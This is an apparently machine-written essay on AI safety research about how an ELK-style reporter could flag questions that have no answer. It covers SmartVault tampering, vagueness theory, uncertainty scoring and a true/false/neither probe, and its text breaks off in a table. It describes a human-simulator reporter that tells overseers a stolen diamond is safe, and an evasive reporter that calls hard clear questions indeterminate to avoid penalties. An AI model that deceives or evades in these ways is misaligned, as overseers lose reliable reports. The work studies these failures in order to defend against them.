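# How an AI reporter can signal that a question has no answer, rather than that it does not know the answer

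## What a reporter is, and the difference between no answer and an unknown answer

In AI safety research, a reporter is a system trained to answer questions about the information inside another AI model, called the predictor. Reporters matter because a capable predictor may contain information that its users cannot check themselves, such as whether a camera feed shows what is really in a room.

Most questions people would ask a reporter are clear questions, meaning that they have a definite answer whether or not anyone knows it. Some of these are hard clear questions, whose answers cannot be worked out or checked by the overseers, the people who train and question the reporter. A few questions are indeterminate. They have no definite answer because the meaning of their words does not settle the case. A reporter that doesn't know the answer to a clear question can accurately say "I don't know",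 but the same reply to an indeterminate question is misleading because it suggests that someone better informed could answer it.

### The SmartVault

The standard example of a reporter comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. It describes a SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owners do not know how to work the actuators, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people like best.

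Some action sequences lead to a good video only because, for example, they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The owners can install more cameras, but a strong enough search may find sequences that fool those too.

Yet the predictor forecast the video correctly. If it predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft, its internal computation must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge and propose the reporter as a way to extract it. They picture the reporter as a second output attached to the predictor. It shares the part of the computation that works out what is happening, but it answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" instead of producing a video.

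Training a reporter is difficult because people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. Training it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is plain to see, may not make it answer honestly in hard ones. To show why, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. Two quite different reporters then pass the training.

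For each variable in the human's network, the direct translator finds the corresponding function of the predictor's variables. For example, the human may think of the diamond as "inside the SmartVault" or "in a robber's pack", while the predictor stores what lies at each point in space. The direct translator looks up the point where the diamond is and converts it into the human's terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and computes what a human who saw them would believe.

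The two reporters give identical answers in easy cases, so the training score doesn't favour the direct translator. If the human labellers make mistakes, the score favours the human simulator, which copies them. The reporters' answers differ only when the vault's AI finds a plan that people cannot follow. The human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe when it is gone.

In its announcement of the work, ARC described the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues considered only questions whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what had happened. For other questions, the mapping has a further problem, because the direct translator needs one function for each human concept, and in some situations human usage does not determine a single function.

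### Two reports of 50%

Suppose that the reporter attaches a probability to each answer, and that it gives 50% in two different cases.

In the fake-diamond case, an overseer asks whether someone has swapped the diamond for a fake. The predictor's information favours neither possibility, and the reporter outputs 50%. In the rebuilt-diamond case, a machine has taken the diamond apart atom by atom and put every atom back in its old place, and the predictor has tracked the whole process. An overseer asks whether the stone on the pedestal is the same diamond as before, and the reporter again outputs 50%.

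The fake-diamond report is a warning. The overseer should hold back approval of the plan and look for evidence by sending in a jeweller, adding a sensor, asking whether anyone came near the pedestal, or giving the reporter more computing time. The overseer can also use the reported probability directly. If the diamond is worth a million dollars, the expected loss is half a million, so it makes sense to spend a good deal on finding out whether it is fake.

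None of this helps with the rebuilt diamond, since a jeweller will only find that the stone is flawless. The overseer should ask about the underlying facts (whether a machine dismantled the stone, whether any atom is missing, who gave the order) and then work out why it mattered whether the diamond was "the same". An insurer who wants to know if the owner still has a stone of that quality can treat it as the same. A museum that values the object's unbroken history may decide that it has lost something. If no purpose settles the question, people can choose a rule.

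Even when a question is ambiguous, the underlying facts can still be clear. Christiano and colleagues discuss a case in which somebody replaces a chair one tiny piece at a time within a minute. It may be ambiguous whether the result is the same chair, but it would be clearly wrong to report that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

The two diamonds also need different treatment in training. Overseers who penalise a reporter for not giving a definite answer about the rebuilt diamond teach it to invent answers, but if they don't penalise it for this with the fake diamond, they teach it to avoid answering.

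*Vagueness Without Ignorance* (Dorr, 2003) describes two cases with the same structure. Somebody can see a glass just well enough to know that it is between 60% and 70% full. If a questioner who cannot see it asks whether it is at least 65% full, "I don't know" is exactly the right reply. If the questioner asks whether the glass is pretty full, "I don't know" is a bad reply, because the questioner will take it to mean that the other person cannot see the glass very well. "It's around two-thirds full" or "It's a borderline case" would be better. Similarly, a 50% report on the rebuilt diamond may lead the overseer to think that the predictor has lost track of the atoms. However, Dorr's questioner knows that the respondent is cooperative and honest, and overseers cannot assume that of a reporter.

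### Vagueness, ambiguity and ways of being exact

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, uses invented adjectives for whole numbers to distinguish vague words from ambiguous ones. A number is "nice-1" if it is greater than 15 and not nice-1 if it is less than 13. This word is vague because its meaning is incomplete, with no rule for 13, 14 or 15. "Nice-2" has two separate definitions, "greater than 15" and "greater than 14". This word is ambiguous, since 15 is nice-2 under the second definition but not the first. "Nice-3" means only "greater than 15". Fine observes that the sentence "there are infinitely many nice-3 twin primes" (primes that differ by two) may be impossible to decide but is certainly neither vague nor ambiguous, so it is a good model of a question that is clear but hard.

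A precisification is one way of making a vague or ambiguous term exact, so that the question has a definite answer. Under one precisification of "nice-1", 14 is nice, and under another, only numbers from 16 upward are. Both are admissible, meaning they are consistent with how competent speakers use the term. A line at 10 is inadmissible because it would make 12 nice, and the rule excludes 12.

"The same diamond" works much the same way. On one precisification, an object is the same if it consists of the same atoms in the same arrangement, so the rebuilt diamond is the same diamond. On another, the object must have existed without interruption, which the rebuilt diamond did not. Ordinary usage gives some support to each. People call a watch the same watch after a watchmaker takes it apart and reassembles it, but many would say that a sandcastle rebuilt from the same sand is a new one. A witness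 is a pair of admissible precisifications that give opposite answers, offered as proof that a question is indeterminate.

### Three positions on borderline cases

Philosophers disagree about what a borderline case is, and a reporter's "no answer" output would mean something different on each view.

Fine's own account is supervaluationism. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making the language completely precise (every admissible "precisification"), false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. The account preserves logical connections between vague words. If a blob is on the border between pink and red, "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither true nor false, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no admissible precisification makes both true. Three-valued logic, which adds "indefinite" to true and false, has trouble delivering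 this result. For a supervaluationist, a no-answer output means that the admissible precisifications disagree, and a witness is the natural evidence for it. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, objects that the account is circular, because nobody can say which precisifications are legitimate without already relying on the idea of a determinate fact. For a reporter, this means that somebody has to judge whether the two precisifications in a witness are admissible, and supervaluationism provides no independent test.

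Epistemicism denies that any questions are indeterminate in the sense used so far. According to Williamson (1997), in *Précis of "Vagueness"*, a vague sentence about a borderline case is still true or false, but nobody can find out which. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson traces this ignorance to tiny differences in meaning. Had people used the word "bald" very slightly differently, its standard would have been slightly stricter, and "Jack is bald" might have been false even though Jack had the same hair. Speakers cannot detect such a shift, so anyone who gets a borderline case right is right partly by luck and does not know the answer. An advantage of this view is that it leaves ordinary logic unchanged. It implies that a no-answer output about the rebuilt diamond means that an answer exists but nobody can find it out. The output can still be useful, because Williamson distinguishes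 obstacles that lie in the world from obstacles that lie in the words. In this case the obstacle lies in the words, so an overseer who agrees with him still has no reason to send for the jeweller.

Field holds that in some cases there is no fact to be ignorant of. One of his examples is the word "heavier" before Newton, when people did not distinguish mass from weight. Their usage did not settle whether an object on the Moon was heavier than one on Earth if it had more mass but weighed less, and no further study of the two objects could settle it. Field finds epistemicism "beyond belief" because it blurs the distinction between facts that nobody can verify and questions with no fact behind them. Scientists have needed that distinction. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether distant events were simultaneous in an absolute sense, but disagreed about whether there was a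 fact there at all. On Field's view, a no-answer output means that there is nothing to know and that even guessing is misguided.

Field also gives this attitude a numerical form, which bears directly on the two 50% reports. Start with three possibilities for a statement A: determinately true, determinately false, or neither. Give them probabilities *q*₊, *q*₋ and *q*₀, which add up to 1. The degree of belief in A is then *q*₊ and the degree of belief in not-A is *q*₋, so that

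belief in A + belief in not-A = 1 − *q*₀.

For the fake diamond, *q*₀ is zero, and the reporter would output 0.5 for "swapped" and 0.5 for "not swapped". If it is certain that the rebuilt diamond is a borderline case, it would output 0 for "the same" and 0 for "not the same". Reporting two numbers distinguishes these cases, whereas a single 50% could mean either.

Some philosophers who accept indeterminacy think one half is the right degree of belief in a plain borderline case. The single 50% would then be correct for both diamonds and would not help the overseer tell them apart. Field raises another difficulty. A person with only a rough idea of the odds may put the chance of a swap somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7. The lowest values for "swapped" and "not swapped" are then 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.5 even though the question is clear. Field replies that such lower bounds usually obey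 different mathematical laws from his degrees of belief, and that they leave out information about the person's state of mind. Both points are fair, but they are of little use to an overseer who sees only the two numbers for one question.

### Whether uncertainty scores separate the causes

Researchers have many ways to extract a confidence score from a language model. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these scores behave differently when a question has no single answer, using 539 triplets of questions. The researchers started with questions that have several correct answers and had GPT-5 rewrite each one in three ways. Human annotators checked the rewrites and often corrected them. The first version has a single correct answer, so only missing knowledge can cause uncertainty. The second, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English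 Civil War", accepts any of several answers. The third, such as "When was that building constructed?", leaves out something essential, and the right response is to ask which building.

The team tested 16 scoring methods on two Llama models, one Gemma model, one Qwen model and GPT-4.1. To grade a method, they discarded up to 75% of the answers, starting with those it marked as most uncertain, and measured how much the quality of the rest improved. A grade of 0 is no better than discarding at random, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The grades below are for three of the methods, averaged over the five models. Semantic density measures how much of a model's probability lies close in meaning to its main answer. Stated confidence is the model's own estimate that its answer is correct. Sequence entropy measures how improbable the model's sampled answers are on average.

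| Method | Missing knowledge only | Several correct answers | Single-answer and ambiguous questions mixed | All three kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |

Each of the 16 methods did worse, on average, when missing knowledge was not the only cause of uncertainty. Results varied by model, and on the smallest Llama, sequence entropy improved slightly on questions with several correct answers, from 0.608 to 0.643.

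Uncertainty scores tend to be too high when a question has several correct answers and too low when it is ambiguous. A model that knows *N* equally good answers gives each a probability of 1/*N*, so a score based on the negative logarithm of the probability rises to log *N*, as though the model knew less. When a question is ambiguous, the model tends to settle on one reading and answer it consistently, so the scores show less uncertainty than they do for plain wrong answers. So assuming the reporter gives 50% for the rebuilt diamond may be optimistic. A reporter built on such a model might well pick one sense of "same" without saying so and output 95%.

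The models almost never asked what an ambiguous question meant. The smallest Llama did so for 19 of the 539 ambiguous questions (3.5%) and Qwen for 4 (0.7%), while Gemma, the larger Llama and GPT-4.1 never did. These figures deserve some caution, because the prompt told the models to provide only the answer, in one sentence, which probably discouraged questions. The five models also date from 2024 and 2025, and none is a reasoning model. Every ambiguous question in the set has a definite answer once someone supplies the missing detail, so Goloburda and colleagues did not test borderline cases like the rebuilt diamond, where there may be no missing detail to supply. Their results do show that a single score from any of the methods they tried is a poor guide to why a model is uncertain.

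### Four outputs, and a reporter that abuses them

If one number cannot signal that a question has no answer, the reporter needs another way to do so, and there are four main designs. The reporter can use a third truth value and sort statements into true, false and neither. It can use a no-fact label, separate from "I don't know", for questions that have no answer. It can give an answer for each precisification, or way of making the question precise, for example by saying that the rebuilt diamond is the same stone by its atoms and a different one by its history. Or it can request disambiguation by asking the overseer which sense of "same" is relevant.

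Two of these, the third truth value and the no-fact label, let the reporter decline to answer outright, and a request for disambiguation at least postpones the answer. An abstention is any output that declines to answer, whatever the reason given. Training can favour abstentions on hard clear questions, because a "yes" or "no" may be wrong and therefore penalised, while the no-fact label goes unpenalised if the overseers accept it without being able to check it. This can produce an evasive reporter, one that labels hard clear questions indeterminate instead of answering them.

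The fake-diamond case can be changed so that the predictor's computation does represent the swap. When asked whether the diamond on the pedestal is the one that was there yesterday, an evasive reporter outputs that there is no fact of the matter, because it depends on what "the same diamond" means. The overseer has learned from the rebuilt diamond that inspection is pointless when a question has no answer, and so does not send for the jeweller.

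## ARC's proposal: train and judge the reporter only on unambiguous questions

Christiano and colleagues handle questions that have no answer by leaving them out. They would train the reporter on questions that people think they can answer unambiguously, and they count a training method as a failure only if the resulting reporter gets a clear question wrong. No training question then needs a label meaning "this has no answer", so nobody has to design one. Training can still produce an evasive reporter, and the likelihood depends on how the overseers score its answers.

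### Which questions the reporter has to answer

Christiano and colleagues call their goal narrow elicitation. It covers only questions that already mean something to the people asking them and would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. This excludes questions with unclear definitions and questions that people could ask only after learning new concepts. Christiano and colleagues accept that important events may happen that nobody knows how to ask about.

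The overseers do not need to be able to find the answer themselves. In the comments on ARC's announcement of the report, Cotra described a robber who steals the diamond and hacks the camera with technology too complicated to explain to people. The reporter is still expected to say whether the diamond is in the room, because people understand that outcome even if they cannot follow the method.

Xu wrote in the same discussion that it is unambiguous whether a given state of the world contains a diamond, although it may be ambiguous whether people could detect it. Ramana Kumar, a commenter, replied that these are the same ambiguity. Kumar argued that a diamond that is really there should be detectable if every possible observation counts, including those people could make after disabling any nanobots that filter their view. ARC conceded that it had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but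 argued that it is easy to construct toy universes in which the diamond has clearly stayed in the room and no sequence of human actions would reveal this.

That answer seems right. The state of the world settles the question in the toy universe, even though the observers cannot reach the evidence, but it does not settle the question about the rebuilt diamond.

The restriction to clear questions also applies to the test for success. A reporter passes if it never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer. To show that a method fails, a critic needs a question that is unambiguously about something in the world, and two very different answers to it. If the answers are estimates of a quantity, they must differ by much more than any vagueness in how people define it. For example, a reporter that counts six people in a room when a seventh is standing in the doorway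 has not failed.

### Why borderline cases might not matter

Christiano and colleagues' main argument for leaving out borderline cases is that people don't need to resolve them to secure a good future, which they compare to guarding the diamond. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, people can postpone the hard questions about what they want. If the world is going well, people can see that they are safe without ruling on borderline cases, and by the time it is ambiguous whether they are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong.

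ARC also sketches how an AI could choose between plans using only answers to clear questions. A person considers the versions of themselves who would exist a day later under different plans, asks ordinary questions about each, such as whether that version missed a meal, and picks the one they would most trust to make the next decision. This avoids asking the reporter how good a plan's consequences are, which would go far beyond narrow elicitation. The chosen later self picks a successor in the same way, forming a long chain. People far along the chain may understand matters that nobody understands today, such as whether an alien form of life has moral value. The scheme assumes that an AI can fairly easily keep people safe while it gathers resources for them, and that people will accept an AI that mostly waits for them to make up their minds.

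If the argument holds, overseers can treat "it's ambiguous whether these people are alive" exactly like "these people are dead" and reject the plan.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter under ARC's announcement, had no objection to a reporter limited to judgments that people are good at making, but he worried about assuming that people are competent at every judgment of interest until something goes wrong. Whether a diamond is "the same" depends partly on how people define sameness, which causes trouble if anything is optimising toward cases where the details of the definition matter.

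The SmartVault's search procedure is such an optimiser. Suppose it is hard to stop a robber but easy to let the robber grind up the diamond and then rebuild it from the dust. If the reporter happens to answer "yes, the same diamond" for rebuilt stones, the search will find these plans and favour them. Borderline cases could then be common, even though they are rare in ordinary life. Overseers can reject such plans only if they learn that the case is borderline, and narrow elicitation doesn't require the reporter to reveal this.

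There is also a practical reason to start with clear questions, whether or not they are enough for safety. Every method that Christiano and colleagues considered could fail on clear questions, so they didn't need borderline cases to find its flaws.

### Asking why something looks the same

For cases where sameness is unclear, Christiano and colleagues suggest asking a different question. They care most about the causal history behind the observation that people look safe. In the ordinary history, the AI met people's needs, they went on living normally, and working cameras recorded it. In the alternatives, the camera points at a moving picture, actors pretend to be happy, or tiny computers control some of the people's neurons. All of these can look normal, but only because somebody worked to make them look that way. A moving picture could show almost anything, so someone must have chosen to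 make it show people going about their day.

The reporter has to indicate whether the ordinary history is true, but if it is false, the reporter need not describe what happened instead. Christiano and colleagues would accept even "it just happened by chance" when the truth involves technology that people don't understand, because the overseers would still learn that the ordinary history is false.

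In one of ARC's examples, an AI might represent the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects. If somebody asks it whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, it should still answer "yes", because in human terms the chair's persistence explains why it looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. If someone secretly swapped in an identical chair at 7:05, the reporter must not answer that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. The same rule applies if somebody replaced the chair piece by piece.

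In an old Greek puzzle, people replace the planks of the ship of Theseus one at a time over many years until none of the original wood remains. The ship keeps its appearance because they choose similar planks. Christiano and colleagues don't much mind whether the reporter calls it the same ship, but they do want the reporter to distinguish it from a ship that nobody has touched and from one that looks the same by pure chance.

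This works well for the rebuilt diamond, whose history is clear, and it makes it harder for the reporter to evade questions about the fake. "It depends on what you mean by the same diamond" does not answer "Does the stone look the same because nobody touched it?" If the overseer approves a plan only when the reporter affirms the ordinary history, a vague reply counts as a warning, and the overseer calls the jeweller.

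The method works only to the extent that people have an ordinary account in mind of how something came about. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he answers "7" because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation, because people have no more detailed account of such choices that the machines' interference could contradict. But if a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts, and it makes him answer "Paris" when Alice asks for the capital of France, the reporter must not say that he learned it in school.

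Outdated concepts raise a harder problem. People once blamed disease on miasma, or bad air. Suppose the overseers still do, while the AI knows about viruses. Ten people catch flu at a party, and the overseers ask whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues think the reporter should answer "yes", since something real causes such clusters of illness and the overseers' word refers to it, however crudely. If a bioterrorist had instead used the guest list to poison everyone on it, the answer should be "no", because the illnesses would resemble the effects of miasma only by coincidence.

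These two verdicts are plausible, but many cases are less clear. Ten guests who drank from the same contaminated well might or might not count as victims of miasma. Even the correct "yes" could mislead, because the overseers might respond by perfuming the house. Christiano and colleagues say they would never accept a case about miasma as a convincing counterexample to a training method, because the human theory is too poor to support unambiguous statements. They consider the right behaviour here a problem for philosophy, not machine learning.

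In ARC's last example, an AI has to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so the reporter need not answer "Is that really a strawberry?" The overseers can ask why the thing on the plate looks like one. If somebody picked it from a plant, they can ask where the plant came from. A plant that the AI assembled with the right DNA would be another borderline case, but an ordinary plant grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and further questions eventually lead back to a plant that was alive before the AI did anything unusual. If the AI built the strawberry directly, the reporter can answer the first question only by saying that the atoms came together by chance or that something beyond human understanding happened.

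Asking about a strawberry's history is most useful to people who want an ordinary strawberry. Someone who orders an artificial one already knows that its history is strange, and still has to decide whether it is good enough to count as a strawberry.

### A loss that forgives most answers

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how bad each answer is. The simplest loss compares the reporter's answers with those of human labellers. It favours the human simulator when labellers make mistakes, and also when they choose arbitrarily. For instance, labellers who must answer "yes" or "no" about rebuilt diamonds might usually choose "yes" for no particular reason.

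Christiano and colleagues therefore propose a more lenient rule. The reporter gives an answer A, and the training process generates an alternative A′. If a person judges A to be unambiguously worse than A′, the reporter gets a loss of 1. Otherwise it gets a loss of 0. If the human judgments are nearly perfect, an honest answer should never be unambiguously worse than any alternative.

The table applies this rule to three situations, with "indeterminate" as a possible answer.

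| Situation and question | Loss for "yes" | Loss for "no" | Loss for "indeterminate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is plainly on the pedestal. "Is the diamond there?" | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1, depending on how strict the overseers are |
| Someone may have tampered with the camera, and the overseers cannot tell. "Is the diamond there?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A machine has rebuilt the diamond atom by atom. "Is it the same diamond?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

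The reporter is not penalised for answering "indeterminate" in the second and third situations, and is penalised in the first only if the overseers treat needless vagueness as a clear error. If tampering fools the overseers completely, "indeterminate" can even score better than a truthful "no", because they will confidently mark the "no" as wrong but may excuse "indeterminate" as overcautious. The rule also doesn't teach the reporter to recognise borderline cases, since all three answers about the rebuilt diamond score the same.

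Christiano and colleagues point out a related weakness. If the reporter gave a 10% probability that the diamond would stay in the room, and it stayed, that answer would not be unambiguously worse than 90%, because unlikely things happen. Most predictions would therefore go unpenalized.

ARC expects to fix this by changing what the reporter receives. In its more detailed design, the predictor sees the earlier footage, the actions and the later footage, and samples one complete version of what happened. The reporter answers questions about that version. The diamond is either there or not in any single version, so the reporter has no reason to hedge. To get a probability, the overseers sample many versions and count how often the reporter gives each answer.

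The same design could help distinguish the two diamonds whose reports were both 50%. For the possible fake, an honest reporter would answer "swapped" in about half of the versions and "not swapped" in the rest, so its ignorance would show up as disagreement between versions. For the rebuilt stone, every version would contain the same dismantling and reassembly, so the question would have no definite answer in any of them. But an evasive reporter could imitate this second pattern by answering "indeterminate" every time, and the overseers would need another way to catch it.

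Trainers could be strict and penalise "indeterminate" whenever they know the answer. If the training set contains only questions that people think they can answer, the reporter will then learn never to use the label on questions of that kind. Training will not determine what it does on other questions. A reporter could pass perfectly by correctly answering every question that resembles the training questions and outputting "indeterminate" for all others. It would have to recognise which questions resemble the training set, but this is probably not much of an obstacle. Christiano and colleagues expect a sufficiently powerful model to "know" whether an input could plausibly have appeared in training.

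ARC also suggests training an AI critic to point out ways in which a human judgment might be mistaken. It accepts that people may often end up making no judgment, as long as enough cases remain in which they are confident, with an error rate of perhaps one in a billion. This protects honest reporters from mistaken penalties, but it may also give a reporter more room to misuse "indeterminate", since it isn't penalized for that answer when people withhold judgment.

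An evasive reporter would still fail the test for success described earlier, because if the predictor represents the theft, "there is no fact of the matter" is a far worse answer than "someone has swapped the diamond". But only a judge who knows about the theft could recognize this, and the loss depends on overseers who don't know about it.

### Letting the reporter answer "ambiguous"

In early 2022, researchers discussing ARC's proposal disagreed about whether a reporter could safely extend a human concept beyond the cases that people can label. The sceptics started from the requirements that a reporter be safe and useful. A safe reporter never wrongly answers "yes", although it may wrongly answer "no". A useful reporter answers "yes" to at least one case outside the "easy set" of cases that people can recognise and answer perfectly.

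If a training method always met both requirements, developers could use it repeatedly to train better reporters. They would train a reporter on the easy set and find a new case to which it answers "yes". Since the reporter is safe, that answer must be correct, so they could add the case to the easy set and train another reporter, perhaps with different sensors. If each round succeeded, they could continue until no cases were left and would then have a reporter that is right about everything.

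The sceptics thought this was too good to be true, though they found no formal contradiction and did not show that the process would ever finish. The process is certainly fragile, because later reporters would learn from any error as though people had checked it. If each added case had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error after a thousand additions would be about 63%.

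Their deeper doubt was about how people extend concepts to strange cases. In their example, a pet dog needs an operation, and a robotic surgeon turns its whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, so the dog can no longer digest any food on Earth and will starve. An owner who has never heard of this and asks only "Is the dog healthy?" may get a "yes". Mirror-imaging a diamond does no harm that its owner would care about, and neither does rotating the dog or the diamond. To know which changes matter, the reporter must know what people value in dogs and in diamonds, but the training set contains only factual questions.

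Looking at the dog's history might not help much here. The owner agreed to an operation, so they expect a history in which the dog looks well because a surgeon treated it. "Will the dog be able to eat?" has a clear answer, but somebody has to think to ask it.

One reply to the sceptics was to drop their assumption that each question has a true "yes" or "no" answer in every case. The rebuilt diamond may have no true label, and the reporter can call that case "ambiguous". The reporter has to recognise easy cases, solve some hard ones that are unambiguous, and answer "ambiguous" to everything else. The planner, the part of the system that searches for plans, then looks only for plans that get a "yes". To make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano, it can aim for a future in which there is clearly nobody in the volcano, without knowing whether every possible arrangement of molecules counts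 as a person.

The reply fits well with the argument that a good future contains few borderline cases. It would also save the dog if the reporter answered "ambiguous", because the planner would then choose another operation. The sceptics had already considered a reporter that knows when to stop, and they objected that knowing this depends on human values. The objection is strong for the dog but not for every case, because many situations that people cannot label are still unambiguous, like the hidden theft. A reporter could answer these without resolving any hard question about values. The reply leaves open who checks that a case labelled "ambiguous" really is.

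### Safe and useless

A reporter could answer "ambiguous" to everything outside its training set. Suppose a skilled robber attacks the SmartVault and the planner considers 1,000 plans. Ten are simple enough for the overseers to see that they all fail. The other 990 are too complicated for people to follow. Of these, 90 protect the diamond, 840 visibly lose it, and 60 lose it but make the camera show it on the pedestal.

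The direct translator answers "yes" to the 90 good plans. The human simulator answers "yes" to 150 plans, 60 of which lose the diamond. The reporter that always answers "ambiguous" never gives a false "yes", so it satisfies the safety requirement, but it approves no plans and the robber takes the diamond. The sceptics likewise observed that their own definitions need both requirements. Without the usefulness requirement, a reporter could memorise its training answers and refuse all other questions, and without the safety requirement it could answer at random.

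The reply avoids this by requiring the reporter to solve some unambiguous hard cases, but solving only some of them is a weak requirement. One participant pointed out that a reporter could keep improving forever and still gain very little. Suppose the easy set contains only plans that last up to an hour. The reporter could learn to accept the same plans with one idle second at the end, then with two, and so on. Each round would add new cases without bringing the reporter any closer to detecting a hidden theft.

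A stronger requirement would make the reporter answer a certain percentage of the remaining cases. Another participant's argument shows how this conflicts with safety. If two rules agree on all the training cases but disagree on a new one, a reporter that has only the training answers cannot be certain which rule is right, so it cannot safely answer "yes". "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "the camera shows a diamond on the pedestal" are two such rules, and they disagree exactly when someone has tampered with the camera. Applied strictly, this argument would rule out nearly all learning from examples, so a workable safety requirement must allow a small risk of error.

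The two rules don't show that the question is indeterminate, although they look rather like a witness and an evasive reporter could offer them as one. No competent speaker thinks that a diamond is on the pedestal merely because a camera shows one there, so the camera rule is not an admissible precisification. The meaning of the words settles the choice between the rules, even though the training answers leave it open.

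A percentage requirement also causes problems when some cases really are borderline. Suppose the reporter must answer 80% of the questions outside its training set, and a third of those questions are like the rebuilt diamond. Answering every clear question gets it to only about 67%, so it has to invent definite answers to some of the borderline ones. The developers could apply the percentage to clear questions alone, but they would then have to work out which unlabelled questions are clear.

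## A probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither

Developers would not have to sort questions into clear and indeterminate ones by hand if they could detect the difference in the predictor's computation. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) presents a tool that comes close to this for language models. The tool, a working version of the third-truth-value design, examines a model's internal state while the model processes a statement and labels the statement true, false or neither.

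### What a probe reads

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called the token's representation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these lists while leaving the model itself unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

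score = *h* · *θ* + *β*

Here *h* is the representation, *θ* the weights and *β* the constant. The weights define a direction in the space of representations, and a token scores higher the further its representation lies along that direction. Researchers take thousands of statements whose truth they know and adjust the weights until true statements score high and false ones score low. The result is a very simple reporter that uses the model's internal representations rather than its written output.

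Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad find three faults in earlier probes. Most of them place every statement on a single line from false to true, which leaves no room for statements the model has no information about. They also treat people's labels as a guide to what the model has learned. A person can check a map and label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false, but the name Bissau may never have appeared in the model's training data. Finally, most of them read only the last token, often a full stop, although the claim may be complete before that token.

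### How the three-way probe works

The new probe is called sAwMIL, short for Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning. In multiple-instance learning, each label belongs to a group of items, called a bag. Here the bag is a statement and the items are the representations of its tokens. A bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive, and negative otherwise.

Suppose the task is to pick out true statements, so "The city of Riga is in Latvia" is a positive bag. Training starts with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. The SVM tries to put every token of every negative bag on the low side. For a positive bag, only the average score has to reach a certain level, because the label doesn't identify which token is positive. That level is calculated as if one token scored +1 and the others −1, so for a bag of eight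 tokens it is (2 − 8)/8 = −0.75.

The trained SVM then scores every token in the positive bags. A token is relabeled positive only if its score falls in the top fraction, whose size the researchers choose in advance, and it belongs to the part of the sentence that completes the claim. In the Riga sentence only "Latvia" can qualify, since nothing before it is true or false. All other tokens become negative. A second, ordinary SVM then trains on the individual tokens with their new labels and supplies the final weights.

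Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad do this three times, to separate true from the rest, false from the rest and neither from the rest. A formula called softmax combines the three results. It rescales each classifier's score to a number *z* and turns the three numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*(label) = exp(*z* of that label) / sum of exp(*z*) over the three labels

Rescaled scores of 2 for true, 0 for false and 1 for neither, for example, give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

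These probabilities may not be reliable measures of confidence, so the probe adds a step called conformal prediction. The researchers set aside some labelled statements for calibration. For each possible label, the probe computes how badly that label fits:

misfit = (1 − (probability of the label − highest probability among the other labels)) / 2

In the example, the misfit is about 0.29 for true, 0.71 for neither and 0.79 for false. For each label, the probe finds the share of calibration statements that fit their correct labels at least as badly, and keeps the label if that share is above 10%. If 30% of the calibration statements have a misfit of 0.29 or more but only 4% reach 0.71, the probe keeps only "true" and outputs it. If 12% reach 0.71, it keeps "neither" too, and abstains. It also abstains if it keeps no label, which means that the statement is unlike the calibration data. On average,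 the kept labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time, provided that new statements come from the same kind of source as the calibration statements.

The probe can therefore return two results other than true or false. "Neither" means that the model has too little support for either the statement or its negation, while an abstention means that the probe's scores do not show which label fits the model.

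### How well it sorts

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the probe on 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, all released in 2024 with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote three datasets, with 7,252 statements about which country a city is in, 6,903 about what a drug treats, and 8,500 about the meanings of words. About half of the statements contain "not".

For the "neither" statements, the researchers invented names. A program learned which letters tend to follow each other in real city names and generated 500 new names. The researchers deleted any that appeared in a geographical database or came close to a real city in a Google search, which left 219. They made up countries, drugs, diseases and nouns in a similar way. The resulting statements include "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia".

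The table gives each method's Matthews correlation coefficient, averaged over the 16 models. The coefficient is 1 if every label is right and about 0 if the labels are no better than chance. The probes were tested on the same kind of statement they were trained on. The three-label SVM is a simpler probe that learns all three labels from the last token alone. The mean-difference probe learns only true and false, from the difference between the average representations of true and false statements. A conformal step then labels a statement "neither" unless it clearly fits exactly one of the two. In the last row, the model itself chooses from a numbered list of answers.

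| Method | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
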